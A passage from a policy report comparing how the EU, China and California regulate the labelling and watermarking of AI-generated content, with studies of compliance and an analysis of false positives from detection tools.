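Under the guidelines' broad interpretation, content such as a portrait of an invented person can be a deepfake if it resembles something that could plausibly have existed. If the folder scene in the Brink ad was AI-made, it would probably have needed a label in the EU. Bruce Blakeman's video of his opponents walking through a park is a harder case, because the classification also depends on the message and the audience's expectations, as well as on how realistic the pictures are.

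The guidelines interpret the Act's lighter rule for satire and art narrowly. When a work is both informative and creative, its informative side takes precedence, so a campaign that attacks an opponent's record with a comic deepfake would probably need the standard label.

Platforms that only carry other people's content have no labelling duty under Article 50. The guidelines encourage them to help, but Article 50 has no equivalent of the Chinese and Californian rules that require platforms to look for marks. Even if a toolmaker complies fully, viewers might therefore see no label.

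The Commission has also endorsed a voluntary code of practice with detailed instructions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has one section on marking by toolmakers and another on labels by publishers, with an optional EU icon. The code has 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that signed the toolmakers' section.

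Companies have a practical reason to sign the code. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow it, and may count adherence in a company's favour when they set a fine. Reed Smith notes that signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

Detection software has to know which watermark to look for, so someone checking a suspicious clip may have to try one company's tool after another. Toolmakers have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a watermark detection system that works across companies. Massin (2026), writing for Google in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, said the company was already working with other AI companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, when it signed the code.

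Text is harder to mark than images because it has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had explained how it would mark text from its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

The EU still has to build much of its enforcement system. Poland's AI office opened on 28 October and was the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The office can inspect companies, fine them and order them to stop using a system. Common technical standards for marking AI content were still unfinished when the duty to mark it began to apply to older systems, so a company could plausibly argue that it did not know exactly how to comply.

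### China's labelling measures

China first required labels on some synthetic audio and video in 2020. In March 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published much more detailed rules and a mandatory technical standard. The rules apply from 1 September 2025 (Inside Privacy, 2025).

Toolmakers must put a hidden record in all AI-generated content. The record contains the toolmaker's name or code and an identification number for the content, which could help officials trace an anonymous author. Content that might confuse the public also needs a visible label. Users can ask for a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves, and the toolmaker must keep a log of the request for at least six months.

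App stores must check an AI app's labelling before they list it. Social media platforms must add a visible notice to an upload in any of three situations:

1. The file contains a hidden record.
2. The user declares that the content is AI-made.
3. The platform's own software suspects that it is.

The third situation covers content that has lost its mark, and no EU or California law described here has an equivalent. Platforms have to guess whether such content is AI-generated, and the Chinese rules set no minimum accuracy for those guesses.

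The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted that China's draft labelling rules set no penalties and left the regulator to use other laws. In April 2026 the regulator penalized the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for labelling failures, citing the Cybersecurity Law among others (TechNode, 2026). The measures included inquiries, warnings and orders to fix the problem, according to China Daily (2026). The regulator also penalized individuals responsible.

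Chinese officials have acted against far more users than companies. In February 2026 they announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode. *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports a higher number of account removals by May. The two account totals may overlap.

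These numbers show that the authorities are active, but they are weak evidence of how many people comply. The 543,000 items included fabricated stories and impersonations of public figures as well as content that was merely unlabelled. OCPL cites another campaign that removed 960,000 items of various kinds in two months, while Chinese internet users upload more than 130 million videos a day. That is about one removal for every 8,000 videos uploaded, and nobody knows how many of those videos needed a label.

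In early June 2026, after several enforcement campaigns, OCPL still found many obviously AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, two large Chinese platforms. This was an informal check with no sample size.

Business incentives explain some of the gaps. Dreamina gives free users videos with a visible watermark and sells versions without one. The rules let toolmakers omit the visible label on request, but not the hidden record. Sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, offer watermark removal, and anyone can remove metadata by taking a screenshot.

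Platforms also mistakenly label human-made work as AI-generated. Users of Rednote and Weibo have complained about AI notices on text they wrote themselves, and some digital artists now livestream their drawing to prove they don't use AI. If platforms wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100 million human-made videos a day, they would mislabel a million of them. A political campaigner whose real footage got such a label would have a serious grievance, especially just before a vote.

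### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI labelling act in 2024 and postponed its start until 2 August 2026. Eight weeks after the act took effect, the state rewrote it with SB 1000. The original act covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, while SB 1000 as enacted covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state (CalMatters, 2026).

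The law requires these toolmakers to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio where this is technically feasible. The mark must name the toolmaker and the system, give the time and date, include a unique identifier, and record whether the system created the content or altered it. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". This is a demanding standard, since the legislature's analysts had already described the technology's weaknesses.

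The duty does not apply to minor edits such as cropping, resizing and colour correction. The law also exempts video games without user-generated content and, until 2029, AI systems designed mainly to assist people with disabilities. Disability advocates had worried that a label on a synthetic voice would mark someone's own words as fake.

Toolmakers must also offer a free service that checks whether their system made or altered a file. If such a service had covered every toolmaker in June 2026, the person who complained about the Brink ad could have uploaded a copy to check it. A match would have been strong evidence against the PAC's denial, but the absence of one would have proved little, because the ad's makers could have used a tool that doesn't mark its output or the broadcast copy could have lost its mark.

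Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that SB 1000 dropped an earlier duty to offer users a visible label. The bill's author argued that visible labels can make unlabelled content look authentic, which is known as the implied truth effect. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for people to learn where content came from.

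California does not yet require platforms to show users the hidden marks in AI content. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for marks that follow widely adopted standards. They must tell users when a mark reliably indicates AI use and must not knowingly remove it. Unlike in China, a platform that finds no mark will not have to investigate further.

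State and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day. That could ruin a small developer but would be a negligible expense for a large AI company. Counting by day should at least avoid some of the dispute in Washington State over whether to count Meta's violations by ad or by request.

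### Tests of toolmakers and platforms

A 2025 study by Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues provides a baseline from before the EU and California duties applied. It examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 38 percent marked their images adequately in a machine-readable way, and 18 percent had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. The study counted each generator once, however many people used it, so the share of all AI images with a mark could be much higher or lower.

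Journalists at the publication Indicator tested the platforms by posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 30 percent of them. This is a direct measure of recall, because the journalists made the posts themselves and knew how many should have had a label.

Both results may have improved since, because the companies behind the most popular tools have signed the EU code and all three laws have begun to apply. Nobody seems to have repeated either test since 2 December, when the EU duty began to cover older systems.

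### Two disclosures in 3,379 files

A much larger study, from October 2026, seems to show almost no disclosure, but its method makes the result hard to interpret. Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting synthetic media, scanned 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads connected with 509 companies. The software flagged 3,379 files, or one in 11, as AI-generated or manipulated, and only two of those came with ad text that mentioned AI (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*).

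Resemble profits when people believe that undisclosed AI is common, and it used its own product to decide which files were AI-made. Even a good detector wrongly flags many files when most of the files it checks are genuine. If the software had wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine files, about 1,060 of its 3,379 flags would have been false.

Let *A* be the number of files that really contain AI. If the software caught all of them, the flags would add up like this:

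*A* + 0.03 × (37,768 − *A*) = 3,379

This gives about 2,320 real AI files, and the other 1,060 or so flags are errors. The 3 percent rate is only an illustration, but small changes in it matter a great deal:

| Share of genuine files wrongly flagged | False flags | Real AI files | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 350 | 3,030 | 90% |
| 3% | 1,060 | 2,320 | 69% |
| 5% | 1,810 | 1,570 | 46% |

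Resemble called its rates minimums because it did not check the audio in most ads. In a separate set of betting and cryptocurrency ads, audio alone revealed 62 of 142 fakes. But the rates are minimums only if the software wrongly flagged few ads.

Detection errors cannot explain why so few ads mentioned AI. Even if only 1,570 of the flagged files were actually made with AI, the two disclosures would be about 0.1 percent of them. The bigger problem is that many advertisers had no duty to disclose. New York's law on synthetic performers in ads, which has applied since June 2026, could not have covered most of the flagged files because they showed no person. The EU guidelines do not require a label on a real product in front of an AI-generated background, or on deepfakes made before August. Resemble could not determine where most of the ads had run, so it could not tell which laws applied.

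The count also covered only the text of the ads, so it left out any notices inside pictures, even though American state laws usually require the notice to be in the picture or video.

Resemble checked 971 files for metadata about their origin and found none. The advertisers may have used tools that don't add it, they may have lost it while editing, or Meta's systems may have removed it from the copies in the Ad Library. Comparing the same files before and after upload would show whether Meta's systems removed it.

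False flags would be an even bigger problem for political monitors, because AI ads are still a small share of political advertising. Suppose 200 of 10,000 political ads use AI, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 180 ads and wrongly flag 294, so most of the ads it flagged would not have used AI.

Detectors have the most trouble with ads that mix real and AI footage. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91 percent on fully AI-generated images but 55 percent when AI had changed only part of a real photograph. This weakens the evidence from the two detection tools that reporters used on the Brink ad, because the dispute was about a single scene in otherwise genuine footage.

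### Toolmakers and publishers abroad

A mark added by the toolmaker can reveal AI use by people who would never label their own content. The operators behind Doppelganger would not tell Europeans that a cartoon was AI-made, but if they used a mainstream image generator, the file would already contain a mark unless they removed it.

The EU law covers foreign toolmakers whose systems are on the EU market. The guidelines exclude companies whose systems are used there only in incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorized ways. American companies have signed the code, which suggests that they expect the law to apply to them, but the EU has not yet tested this by fining one.

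Reed Smith reads the EU guidelines as covering deepfakes on the open internet if people use them in the EU, even when a foreign publisher did not target Europeans. On that reading, a video like the one Derrick Van Orden posted on X about Rebecca Cooke could need an EU label because Europeans can watch it. A European regulator seems very unlikely to fine an American congressman over a Wisconsin race, and it would have little practical means of collecting the money.

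China's rules apply to services inside the country, but not to those Chinese companies offer customers abroad. ByteDance's overseas video generator Seedance 2.0 leaves out the visible watermark by default. People in China can reach it through a virtual private network and post its videos on Chinese platforms, which then have to detect them.

California's law applies to any generative AI system that people in the state can publicly access, wherever its developer is based. The state would struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no assets in the United States. From January 2027, however, it can also act against websites that host AI models for download if they knowingly offer a system that does not add the hidden mark.

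The EU guidelines exempt open-source models that are not complete AI systems, so a campaign could download one and build an unmarked generator around it. California's hosting rule could make such models harder to obtain, even if their makers are in China or Russia. But a site can argue that it did not know a model lacked the mark, and already downloaded copies will keep working.
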